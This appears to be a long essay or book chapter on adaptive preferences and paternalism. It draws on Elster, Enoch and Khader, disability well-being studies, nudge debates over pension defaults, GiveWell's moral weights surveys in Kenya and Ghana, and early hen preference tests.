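A preference can change with someone's circumstances without being adaptive. Elster separates adaptation from learning, partly by asking whether the change would reverse. Someone who prefers the city or the country depending on where she is living is adapting, while someone who has lived in both and prefers the country wherever she is has probably learned something. The Ana who started in the bakery went on wanting it while she was at sea, so by this test both versions of her learned from their two years, though they learned opposite things.

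Elster also excludes what he calls *character planning*, in which a person changes her own desires on purpose. A Buddhist who trains herself to want fewer possessions has decided to do so, whereas the fox's desire changes without his noticing.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, adds that we can't tell whether a preference is adaptive until we know what the person prefers the thing *to*. He imagines a teenager who would most like to compose great music, then to study philosophy, then law. She learns that she isn't talented enough to compose, so she studies philosophy. Her preferences haven't adapted, because she always ranked philosophy above law. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a fox who admits that the grapes look delicious but goes to find other food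 has only made a sensible decision. So has a fox who gives up because reaching them would be exhausting or dangerous.

Real cases are hard to diagnose. Mill strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy but thought the state shouldn't forcibly intervene, because the women entered into it voluntarily. Suppose a woman says she wants to become a man's third wife. She may prefer this to staying single in a community that looks down on single women, or to leaving everyone she knows. Neither preference has to be adaptive. Adaptation becomes a plausible explanation only if she would still choose to be a third wife when she could just as easily marry as an equal. A helper who hears only that she wants the marriage doesn't know which of these explains her choice.

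Enoch does think a truly adaptive preference is usually irrational in some way. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. The teenager who talks herself out of music is in a similar position. Her longing hurts, which is a reason to get rid of it, but the pain is not evidence about whether composing is worthwhile. She may still be much better off without the longing, and Enoch allows that people living under oppression sometimes need to adapt to survive.

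### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch's main example is a young woman, perhaps in South Asia, who eats too little so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. This is common among women where she lives, and Enoch supposes that she wholeheartedly endorses it. He finds it hard to accept that autonomy is only a matter of inner harmony, because she would then be fully autonomous, and the more completely her upbringing had shaped her, the more autonomous she would be.

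He judges the autonomy of her preference by how it came about. He argues that a preference is less autonomous if unjust treatment of the person shaped it, even if she is happy with it. The fox's indifference to the grapes would be suspect in this way if the grapes had been his and Aesop had stolen them. The harm of starving isn't enough to show that her preference lacks autonomy, because in a society that didn't expect it of women, someone might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, and that choice could be her own.

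An injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it shapes the preference in the right way, which Enoch admits he can't define exactly. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with nothing but a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. The kidnapping caused this love, but the love is no less his own. How autonomous a preference is also depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. And a person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and still endorsing it.

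Enoch distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. *Nonalienation* is living by your own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is having the last word. Our reason for not interfering with people is often that we want them to be able to live by their own values. If injustice implanted those values, Enoch thinks this reason weakens, "perhaps all the way to nonexistence". He calls this a dangerous conclusion.

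Enoch also hedges this claim heavily. He says the history of the woman's preference is not itself a reason to interfere, so a helper would need another one, such as the damage to her health. Forcing her to eat would still violate her sovereignty, and interventions are costly and often fail. If eating less is the best of her bad options, the helper would be taking that option away, and Enoch says it may be almost impossible to find out whether it is the best.

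Even if Enoch is right about the woman, his argument gives a reason to doubt that her actual preference is fully hers, but it doesn't establish what she would want instead. A helper who says that she *really* wants an equal share of the food needs separate evidence. The argument may also apply to the helper, because on a demanding theory of justice, almost everybody has many preferences that injustice has shaped. Enoch considers this sad but not implausible.

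### Khader on asking first

Enoch's example of the woman who goes hungry comes from cases reported by the philosopher Serene Khader, who worries more than he does about outsiders misjudging such women. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader argues that outsiders often mistake a trade-off for a distorted set of values. The woman may care about her health as much as anyone does. But if her husband owns the house, and only her sons will support her when she is old, she may be giving up food in exchange for security. A course in self-respect would teach her nothing new, and she might lose her home if she acted on it. Some land or an income of her own would help her more.

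An observer who watches her eat can't tell these explanations apart, just as the cafeteria director couldn't tell from Joe's lunches whether he liked spontaneity or was easily distracted. Outsiders can also wrongly assume that people who live differently from them must be deprived.

Khader still thinks outsiders may question some of the preferences people express. She calls a preference *inappropriately* adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better conditions. She assumes that people generally seek their own basic flourishing, so a preference for going hungry is a sign, though not proof, that something may be wrong. Outsiders should then deliberate with the people concerned about whether the diagnosis is correct and what to do. In this case, they could ask the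 woman why she eats last, what would happen if she stopped, and what she would change first.

This is more practical than arguing about her psychology. If she asks for a bank account, gets one, and starts eating properly, she had probably been making a bargain. If she has a secure income and still goes hungry, it becomes more plausible that she thinks she deserves less, though she may just be devoted to her family.

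Deliberation can go wrong too. A woman may not speak freely in front of her husband, and villagers may tell an aid worker what they think will bring money. The government programme Nussbaum describes may also have partly taught the women what to want, rather than just revealing what they already wanted. But after a year of clean water, few of them would probably ask for the dirty water back, which by Elster's test suggests that they learned something. Enoch and Khader may disagree less than they seem to, since Enoch also insists on separating adaptation from a bargain. But he stipulates that the woman in his example has adapted, whereas Khader asks how anyone would find out.

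### What disabled people say about their lives

Disability is a good test of the diagnosis of adaptation, because many people assume that a severe disability must make life miserable, while many disabled people say their lives are not miserable. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. They call this a paradox because most outside observers think such people's daily lives are undesirable. The interviews were meant to explain the answers rather than to estimate how common they are, and nearly half of this group did not give such a favourable answer.

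Medical staff can be very pessimistic about life with a disability. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, summarizes a 1994 study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought they would say the same if they became quadriplegic. Another, older study Gill lists found no difference in life satisfaction, mood or frustration between 190 physically disabled people and 195 others. Gill compiled the list with Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, and it may well leave out less encouraging results, but a gap between 86% and 17% is hard to explain by selection alone.

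People with *locked-in syndrome* provide a more extreme case. They are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and usually unable to speak, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patient association. They received 91 replies (54%) and excluded 26 with missing answers about quality of life. The remaining 65 people had been locked in for one to 28 years.

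Bruno and colleagues asked 65 people with locked-in syndrome to rate their lives from −5, for the worst period they had ever lived through, to +5, for the best period before they became locked in. The researchers counted anyone who gave 0 or above as happy. By this standard, 47 people (72%) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4. People who had been locked in for longer, had recovered some speech or weren't anxious were more likely to be happy.

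The 72% is probably too high for locked-in people in general, as Bruno and colleagues acknowledge. The most miserable patients may not have replied, and the people left out for missing answers were in more pain than those included. Everyone needed a helper to fill in the form, and it may be hard to tell your wife by blinking that you are miserable. But even if all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, 47 of the 168 (28%) would still have called themselves happy. Most people who imagine being locked in would probably guess a lower figure.

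The link between happiness and time may arise because patients adapt, or because the unhappy ones die sooner and drop out of the sample. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) helps a little to separate these explanations because it followed the same people over time, although only those who survived could be surveyed twice. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, the study surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life. How severely disabled patients were in 2007 didn't predict their quality of life six years later.

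Contented patients may still need help. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 participants reported pain, and most of them hadn't told clinical staff. A doctor who had read only the happiness figures might not think to ask about pain.

*How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Avram Hiller's summary of his own literature review, reports that disabled people typically have good lives but are on average significantly less well off than others. Prejudice and exclusion explain only part of the difference. After people acquire a disability, their well-being usually drops sharply and then recovers, though not to its previous level. Well-being also varies widely by condition. Adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida report well-being comparable to that of non-disabled people, while people with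 spinal cord injuries do worse on average than people with schizophrenia.

### Does the diagnosis assume what it should prove?

*Disability and adaptive preference* (Barnes, 2009) argues against explaining disabled people's favourable reports by saying that they have talked themselves out of wanting what they can't have. This explanation assumes what it is supposed to prove. To say that a deaf woman has adapted to a misfortune, a critic must already know that deafness is a misfortune. Her own testimony is some of the best evidence about that, and the critic has dismissed it. Hearing people's dread of deafness doesn't settle the question, because they may only be attached to what they are used to. Nor is it enough that she lacks an ability others have, since men can't bear children and nobody explains a man's contentment as adaptation to that.

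Barnes holds that physical disability is a *mere difference*, which doesn't by itself make a life worse, though prejudice against disabled people often does. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she complains that critics don't appreciate the special problems of knowledge that arise in discussions of disability. But her argument against dismissing contentment as adaptation doesn't require the mere-difference view. Someone who thinks deafness is on balance slightly bad can agree that he needs evidence for this beyond his own horror at the idea.

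The argument doesn't protect every report of contentment. We know that the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off because malnutrition and dirty water make people ill, whether or not we trust what the women say about their lives. There is similar evidence about some disabilities. Hiller notes that chronic pain and poor sleep play a significant role in lowering well-being among people with multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and rheumatoid arthritis, and it is hard to blame all of that on prejudice. This evidence supports claims about pain, but it doesn't justify a general suspicion of wheelchair users who say they are happy.

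Disabled people can also adapt to how others treat them. If a woman who uses a wheelchair has spent her life in a town full of steps and says she has never much wanted to go out, Enoch's account gives us a reason to wonder whether the steps shaped that preference. The town should build ramps whatever she says, but it doesn't follow that she is wrong to be content with her body.

Critics also reply to Barnes that disabled people may use rating scales differently. A man who gives his life seven out of ten may mean that it is going well for someone with his disability, while his neighbour means simply that it is going well. Bruno and colleagues chose their scale to reduce this problem. It asks people to compare their present lives with their own best and worst memories rather than with other patients. But the scale may introduce the opposite bias and make paraplegic patients' ratings too low,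 because they seem to remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs.

Another reply draws on what people would give up for a cure. Researchers can ask a patient how many years of life he would exchange for full health, or what risk of death he would accept in an operation. Suppose a man expects to live another 20 years with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains into a bag, and would find 17 years without it just as good. On the usual calculation, he values a year with the colostomy at 17/20, or 0.85, of a healthy year. If he also rates his happiness as highly as his healthy neighbours do, critics may suspect that the trade reflects what he really thinks better than the rating does.

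Someone with a colostomy can be happy and still keen to be rid of it. Enoch mentions work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, who are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people with temporary ones, but would still prefer not to have a colostomy. Enoch sees nothing irrational in this, and says that they don't have adaptive preferences in his sense. Their moods have adapted, but they still know that life without a colostomy would be better. So a critic who cites their wish for a cure has good evidence that a colostomy is a nuisance, but can't also claim that they have deceived themselves about it.

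Such trades can also measure the wrong thing. A gay man in a violently hostile town might give up several years of his life to be straight, but his choice would reflect the town more than what it is like to be gay. Some disabled people would likewise be giving up years to escape other people's behaviour. Answers about resuscitation are also hard to interpret. In the locked-in survey, 58% of those who answered, including about half of the happy ones, didn't want doctors to restart their hearts. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the reports of happiness. Perhaps some of these patients were less happy than they said, but a person can enjoy her life and still not want to risk being revived with more brain damage. Only four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia said they wanted it, though it was illegal in France.

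The evidence favours believing disabled people who say they are content, unless there is a specific reason not to. Ben-Moshe's intern can fairly tell Mr R that many people in his position come to value their lives again, and that he, like the emergency staff, may be underestimating his chances. Bruno and colleagues go further and propose a waiting period for newly locked-in patients who ask to die, because well-being may take up to a year to settle.

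### Arneson's pill

If contentment always settled how well someone's life was going, a helper could also succeed by changing what people want. In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would instantly replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are so easy to satisfy that he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime.

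A theory that counts only satisfied desires implies that Arneson would be better off taking the pill. John Rawls objected that such theories treat people as "bare persons", who would drop any loyalty or conviction in exchange for more satisfaction. Arneson's desire for television will exist only if he takes the pill, so refusing it leaves no future self disappointed. This makes him different from a short-sighted smoker who ignores how he will feel at sixty, because the smoker will turn sixty, if he lives that long, whether or not he thinks about it now.

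This can't be a reason to distrust every desire a helper brings about. A child who learns the violin may come to love music that she would never have missed without the lessons. Mr R, too, would be glad later only if the hospital kept him alive. But he would be glad partly about his wife and children, whom he already loves, whereas the pill would make Arneson forget why he ever cared about Sam.

Who makes the change also matters. A therapist may help a locked-in man stop grieving for skiing and take up chess, and he can refuse her help. If she secretly drugged him until he liked chess, he might be just as cheerful, but the new preference would be hers rather than his. Enoch similarly argues that improving people's preferences by unjust means leaves them less autonomous, even when what they now want is good.

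The temptation to change people's wants instead of satisfying them is greatest where satisfying them is expensive. Suppose that the women in Andhra Pradesh had begun to demand clean water, and that the government had a drug that would make them stop minding the old supply. The drug might cost far less than the pipes, and everyone surveyed the following year would say they were satisfied, even though the water would still make them ill.

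## What happens when one judgement is applied to a whole population?

An official who designs a pension scheme for a million workers can't ask each of them about their deeper wishes, the way a doctor can ask Mr R. She has to choose one claim about what workers would want and apply it to everybody. Even if the claim is true of most of them, it will be false of some, and she usually won't know which.

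### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein call their approach *libertarian paternalism*, because nudges steer people towards better choices without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. The best-known nudge is automatic enrolment, in which a company puts new employees into its retirement plan unless they ask to stay out. Many more employees save this way than when they have to sign up.

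The standard they applied in the cafeteria, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", may not leave the employee in charge, as Hausman (2022) explains in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. If choices show what people prefer, an employee who didn't enrol was already doing as well as she could by her own preferences. To call her choice a mistake, the planner has to attribute a second, truer set of preferences to her, which is preference purification again. Hausman doubts that many employees have such a set. They make up their minds about pensions when the form arrives, and the default affects what they decide. They may be content whether the company nudges them into the plan or out of it, much as Ana was glad of whichever life she tried first.

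Sunstein concedes part of this in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018), where he accepts that the standard works best when people already have clear wishes, as drivers using a satnav do, or when they want help with self-control. When people would be content with several outcomes, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer, the standard doesn't determine a single policy. The planner then has to choose on other grounds, using her own judgement.

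Hausman thinks she should admit this. Some rules of prudence, such as saving for old age, hold for most people but not everyone. A cafeteria manager can't know whether putting the healthier food in front will benefit any particular customer, but it will do little harm and probably help many. In Ben-Moshe's terms, such a rule is an external standard, and I think it is easier to defend than a claim to know what each customer really wants. But that defence depends on the rule doing little harm to the people it doesn't fit.

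Sunstein later proposed a *working presumption* that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of her own welfare, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. A regulator should therefore look at what people choose when they know the facts, pay attention and make an active choice. One of his examples is a car buyer who turns down a set of safety features, including a reversing camera, that would have cost her $75. If most drivers who had used such a camera for a year would refuse to give it up for $75, the regulator would have some reason to think that the buyer had made a mistake.

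Sunstein thinks the presumption can be overturned, because even informed people sometimes choose ends that make their lives go badly, for example by risking an early death for little in return. But he urges regulators to be very cautious about saying so. He also doubts that the distinction between means and ends restrains regulators much. Someone who picks an apple over a pear may want the apple itself, a tasty snack or a good life. If her end is a good life, almost everything she chooses is a means to it, and a regulator could correct any of those choices while claiming to respect her ends.

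### Guessing less

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, thinks planners should stop trying to satisfy inferred preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, even if what they want changes from day to day. Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on the display, does well by this standard if the cafeteria sells both at a fair price, and nobody has to decide which he really prefers.

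This avoids many bad guesses, but it gives less help with defaults. The company has to either enrol or not enrol employees who never return the form, and those employees have the same options either way. Some people also want fewer opportunities, such as gamblers who ask casinos to refuse them entry. Sugden could count the right to make that request as one more opportunity, but that wouldn't help a gambler who later wants to cancel the request.

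Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that planners don't know enough to improve on people's own choices. A planner would need to know

- what people truly prefer,
- how strong each of their biases is and how the biases interact,
- what they already do to control themselves,
- how a policy would change those efforts, and
- how all of this differs from one person to the next.

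Suppose a woman finds sweets hard to resist but also exaggerates the harm sugar does, and keeps none in the house. Her two errors may roughly cancel out. A planner who noticed only the temptation and taxed sweets would push her further from what she would want on reflection. She might also relax her own rule because the government seemed to be dealing with the problem.

This is a serious objection to taxes and bans justified as correcting precise amounts of error. It is weaker against a default that people can easily opt out of, because a planner who has to choose some default can choose better than at random without knowing everything on the list.

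### A mandate that suits most people

A judgement that is right about most people can still do more harm than good when it is applied to everyone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government considers making 1,000 workers put part of their wages into a pension. 700 of them would want this if they thought carefully about old age, and each gains 10 units of welfare. The other 300 need the money now, perhaps to pay off a debt or look after a parent, and each loses 30. The gains total 7,000 and the losses 9,000, so the mandate does 2,000 units of harm overall, even though the government correctly judged what 70% of the workers would want.

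If *p* is the proportion of workers whom the mandate suits, it does more good than harm only if

*10p > 30(1 − p),*

which means that it has to suit more than 75% of them. The government might instead enrol everyone automatically and let them leave at a cost of 2 units, for the time and trouble of filling in a form. Or it might leave everyone out and let them join at the same cost.

| Policy | Effect on the 700 | Effect on the 300 | Total |
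|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | +7,000 | −9,000 | −2,000 |
| Automatic enrolment, and all 300 leave | +7,000 | −600 | +6,400 |
| Automatic enrolment, and half of the 300 leave | +7,000 | −4,800 | +2,200 |
| Voluntary enrolment, and all 700 join | +5,600 | 0 | +5,600 |
| Voluntary enrolment, and half of the 700 join | +2,800 | 0 | +2,800 |

An opt-out turns the loss into a large gain if the 300 people it would help use it. If only half of them opt out, the other 150 lose 30 each and the total drops to 2,200. If fewer than 72 opt out, automatic enrolment does harm overall.

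Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stay where the planner puts them, but the same inertia traps the people it doesn't suit. In this example, it is better than voluntary enrolment if everyone acts on their interests, and worse if only half of those who should change their status get round to it. A planner who knows that a default is powerful therefore has a reason to worry about it as well as a reason to use it. (The totals also assume that one worker's gain can make up for another's loss, which someone who thinks that workers have a right to their wages would deny.)

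In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that inertia and weakness of will often make people so bad at pursuing their own goals that the state should sometimes coerce them. She would ban cigarettes, for example. In her view, a ban must serve people's own long-term ends rather than impose alien values on them. It must also work, bring benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way of getting those benefits. She thinks nudges fail the people who most need help, because those people can carry on as before. She also considers nudging manipulative.

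Her case is stronger with different numbers. Suppose the 300 would lose only 3 each under the mandate, and 100 of the 700 would also leave under automatic enrolment, against their own long-term wishes. The mandate then produces a net gain of 7,000 − 900 = 6,100. Under automatic enrolment, 600 people gain 10 each and 400 lose 2 each by opting out, for a net gain of 6,000 − 800 = 5,200. A mandate can be better than automatic enrolment when it does little harm to the people it doesn't suit and many others would leave by mistake.

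But Conly's conditions require the state to estimate these amounts, and Rizzo and Whitman's list shows why that is hard. Overestimating the benefits also does more damage under a ban. If many people leave a pension plan, the planner learns that it may not suit them, but under a ban she has only their complaints, which she may attribute to the weakness she was trying to correct.

### What would people pay to avoid a letter?

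Planners often call a nudge successful if it changes behaviour cheaply, which assumes that the people who changed are no worse off. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, tested this assumption for home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save.

J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* describes the experiment, in which a software company randomly assigned 19,929 households in New York State, all customers of one utility, to receive either up to four reports during the winter of 2014–15 or none. Each report compared the household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size. The last report came with a survey about the following winter, in which recipients might choose between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus four more reports.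 Someone who chose the second offer valued the reports at $1 or more. Other answers could show that a household would give up money to *avoid* the reports. The choices had real consequences, since the utility then sent cheques and reports according to the answers.

On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another winter of reports, and one in five would pay at least $9. But 34% preferred not to receive them even for free. Any household could have cancelled the reports by contacting the utility, so many of these people had presumably not thought it worth the trouble, like the workers in the example who never fill in the form.

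Some of them may have disliked being compared with their neighbours. People were willing to pay $0.69 less for the reports on average when reminded of this comparison in the survey. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel guilty or pressured.

Overall, the second winter of reports increased social welfare by an estimated $0.77 per household. Households bore costs of about $2.10 in money, time, comfort and bad feeling to save energy. An evaluation that ignored those costs, as most do, would have put the gain at about $2.87, almost four times as high. Allcott and Kessler estimate that evaluations might overstate the benefits of all such programmes by $620 million. The size of the gain depends on how they calculate it, and their 2016 draft put it at $0.49, but both versions find a positive gain that is much smaller than it appears when those costs are ignored.

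Allcott and Kessler apply something like Sunstein's presumption when they trust the households' answers, because people who have had the reports for a year know what the reports are like. This is reasonable for a letter about gas bills. Still, someone might pay to avoid a letter because it contains an embarrassing truth that she would be better off knowing, and the study would count her wish to avoid it as a reason not to send the letter.

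In their 2016 draft, Allcott and Kessler predict that too few people would sign up if the reports were opt-in. They prefer to have an algorithm predict which households would benefit most and send the reports only to them. In the published version, they estimate that this would double the gain in welfare. The utility would still extrapolate what its customers want, but it would no longer assume that they all want the same thing.

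### Reminders that affect the wrong people

A nudge can also have its intended effect on average without helping anyone it was meant to help. In *Nudges that hurt those already hurting*, Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which they tried to curb spending by reminding people what else they could do with their money. They distinguish *spendthrifts*, who feel too little pain when paying and so spend too much, from *tightwads*, who feel too much and so spend too little.

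The reminder made the tightwads spend even less and didn't affect the spendthrifts. A planner who looked only at average spending would have seen it fall and thought the reminder a success. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, a second nudge also reduced spending only among people who found spending more painful. It seems to have focused their attention on the pain of paying instead of on the benefits of what they were buying.

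This may happen because people who already worry about money are likely to notice a message about it, while people who don't worry can ignore it. Thunström mentions a similar result from other researchers. When they encouraged people to take charge of their retirement savings, those who wrongly believed they were financially literate responded most.

A laboratory experiment can't show how much damage such reminders do in ordinary life. Calling someone a tightwad also assumes that she spends less than is good for her, and some frugal people would disagree. But whether or not that assumption is right, the spendthrifts, whom the reminder was supposed to help, didn't respond to it.

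### Learning from people who ignore the default

Planners could choose better defaults if they knew what people would want regardless of the default. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck propose a way to estimate this in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). They start with people who choose the same thing however a planner presents the options, and use those people's choices as evidence of what everyone else prefers.

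Suppose a company randomly gives half of its new employees automatic enrolment and the other half a form to sign up. In the first group, 80% end up in the retirement plan. In the second, 45% do. If nobody defies a default just for the sake of it, the company can divide its employees into three groups:

- 45% join the plan even when they have to sign up,
- 20% stay out even when they have to ask, and
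- 35% end up wherever the company puts them.

The first two groups make up 65% of the employees, and about 69% of the people in them (45 out of 65) want the plan. If the remaining employees want it at the same rate, then about 69% of the whole workforce does, and automatic enrolment suits most people.

Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities*, found that people with lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject and weaker numerical skills respond more to many kinds of nudges. When the nudge favoured a better option, it improved their choices more than other people's and so narrowed the gap. But their stronger response also means that people who ignore defaults tend to be richer and better informed than people who follow them, and a pension that suits an accountant may not suit a cleaner who is behind with her rent.

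If only 10% of the employees who follow the default would want the plan on reflection, the share of the workforce that would want it falls from 69% to 48.5%, and automatic enrolment no longer suits a majority. Without an assumption about these employees, the company knows only that between 45% and 80% of its workforce would want to be in the plan.

Goldin and Reck's method can adjust for differences that the company can observe, such as pay, by comparing low-paid employees who ignored the default with low-paid employees who followed it. That helps only if the two groups don't also differ in ways the company can't observe, such as how much they owe or whether they expect to leave soon. People who ignore the default may also be mistaken. If a popular colleague has convinced them that the plan is a swindle, they will stay out under either default, and the method will count their refusal as a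 considered preference.

The method also assumes that employees who follow the default have a preference to discover. On Hausman's account, many may not have formed one. The company could explain the plan to a random sample of new employees and require each to tick yes or no. Nobody in the sample could then get the default by failing to choose, though some would probably tick a box just to finish the form.

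### Asking people like the recipients of aid

Funders of international aid also make one judgement on behalf of many people. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to choose between preventing a child's death from malaria and giving cash to poor families. It compares them using *moral weights*, numbers for how much it values different outcomes. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

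Until 2019, GiveWell took these weights from its own staff. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains that the staff had consulted philosophers and the available research, but almost nobody had asked people in extreme poverty how they would make the trade-off. Donors who used the recommendations mostly preferred to defer to GiveWell. Dan Stein, an economist at the research organisation IDinsight, objected to this in a note included in its 2019 answers to GiveWell. He didn't consider San Franciscans, himself included, "viable arbiters of the trade-off between life and money" for poor Africans.

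GiveWell paid IDinsight to survey people like the recipients, and in 2019 IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 poor people in four areas of Kenya and Ghana. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two main approaches.

In the first, people imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a vaccine or medicine that would reduce this to 15. They said how much they would pay for it, in instalments, for themselves or for their child. The average was about $204 for a child under five. If 200 people each pay that much to reduce a risk of death by 5 in 1,000, they pay $40,763 in total (using the unrounded average) and can expect to prevent one death. IDinsight divided that total by $286, its estimate of what it costs to double a poor person's consumption for a year, and got a moral weight of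 about 143.

In the second approach, people decided how to spend money on their community. For example, one programme would save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. The surveyors increased the number of cash payments to see when people would switch.

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under 5 | Preventing the death of someone older |
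|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| What people would pay to reduce a risk | 143 | 118 |
| How people would spend money on their community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's revised weights, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

By either method, the people interviewed put a higher value on saving lives, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff had. GiveWell had also thought that communities might prefer to save adults, who earn money and look after others, but the respondents put young children first. According to Redfern and colleagues, the results also suggest that people in poor countries value reductions in the risk of death more highly than researchers assume when they scale down figures from rich countries.

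The direction of these results is more credible than the numbers. At first, only 34% of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk, though most got it right after one or two explanations. In an earlier pilot, making an imaginary vaccine thirty times as effective only about doubled what people would pay, so the estimated value of a life depends heavily on which risk the researchers ask about.

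People also disagreed with one another. In the community choices, 38% always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash payments. Another 8% always chose the cash, and 54% switched at some point. Those who would never switch made up 52% of respondents in Ghana and 24% in Kenya. The implied value of a life was $200,877 in Ghana and $14,499 in Kenya. Divided by $286, these come to about 702 and 51, so the Kenyan figure is close to what GiveWell's staff had assumed for children. The margins of error were several times larger than the estimates, so the two countries may not really differ this much, but a single average could easily be wrong for both.

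### What GiveWell did with the answers

GiveWell moved its weights toward the survey's results, partly for other reasons, and set the weight for a death at any age at 100. It reported that this made no major difference to how it allocated money among charities that year. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with more influence, saying it pushed GiveWell to fund more health charities, especially those that save young children. Both accounts could be right if the survey's effect on funding came after that year.

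In 2020, GiveWell wanted a separate weight for each age, but the survey in Kenya and Ghana didn't help much. For example, respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds, probably because the samples were small. GiveWell (2020) wrote that it didn't really trust the results as a coherent picture of people's preferences. It surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and gave their answers 60% of the weight. It gave 10% to a former set of staff weights and 30% to a standard measure of years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for the Kenya and Ghana survey.

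The forum post *Hard problems in GiveWell's moral weights approach* argues that donors are in no better position to answer these questions than the people the aid is for. This seems fair, but GiveWell asked donors only how to compare deaths at different ages. It continued to value preventing a death about 100 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year, a ratio the survey had helped to raise.

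GiveWell's treatment of the 38% is harder to assess. It accepted that their answers might be sincere, but found them unhelpful for deciding how to spend limited money. It also suspected that some respondents had given answers they thought would sound virtuous. Outside the survey, people in poor countries usually pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests that they value health less than they say. But they may pay little because they don't know how well it works. As with Joe's lunches, an observer can treat either what people say or what they buy as the mistake.

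In 2025, IDinsight ran new pilots in Kenya and India to test the suspicion that respondents' answers were insincere or confused. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* explains that researchers had respondents repeat the questions in their own words, gave them time to think, and tried techniques meant to reward honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash payments would make them give up one child's life. When the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to family planning, nearly everyone refused to trade.

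Many of these people gave moral reasons for refusing. That makes confusion a less likely explanation, though they may still have wanted to make a good impression. If they were sincere, they were rejecting the idea that a life has a price, not naming a very high one. GiveWell can't include that view in its calculations without changing it.

GiveWell (2025) is also dissatisfied with its weights, which it describes as the product of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments. It now uses 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 84 for a newborn. In *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, GiveWell says it is considering how to make more room for moral views that place greater importance on income. If it doubled the value it places on consumption, some programmes it now rejects might qualify for funding. That would please the respondents who always chose the cash, but go against the larger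 number who would never choose it over a child's life.

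## How can anyone judge what animals would want?

Unlike the people IDinsight interviewed in Kenya, who could reject a question and explain why, a hen can't tell anyone that they have misunderstood her. People who keep animals have therefore often judged what the animals want by imagining themselves in the animals' place. Since the early 1970s, researchers have checked such guesses by giving animals choices, such as letting a hen walk to either side of a cage.

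### From buffalo to chicken wire

Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, trace the idea of testing animals' preferences to the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, who sat on a British committee that reported on farm animals in 1965. Thorpe described African buffalo that had been captured, kept in pens and then released in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they tried to get back into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of a park official's office. Since the buffalo had lived in both places, Thorpe thought people could legitimately "ask" them which they preferred.

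The committee had criticised the thin hexagonal "chicken wire" on the floors of hens' cages because a hen's foot seemed badly adapted to grip it. This criticism led to an experiment in 1973, in which two researchers housed hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recorded where the birds spent their time. The hens had no strong preferences, but on the whole they favoured the chicken wire. The committee's guess about what hens would want was humane and sensible, but apparently wrong.

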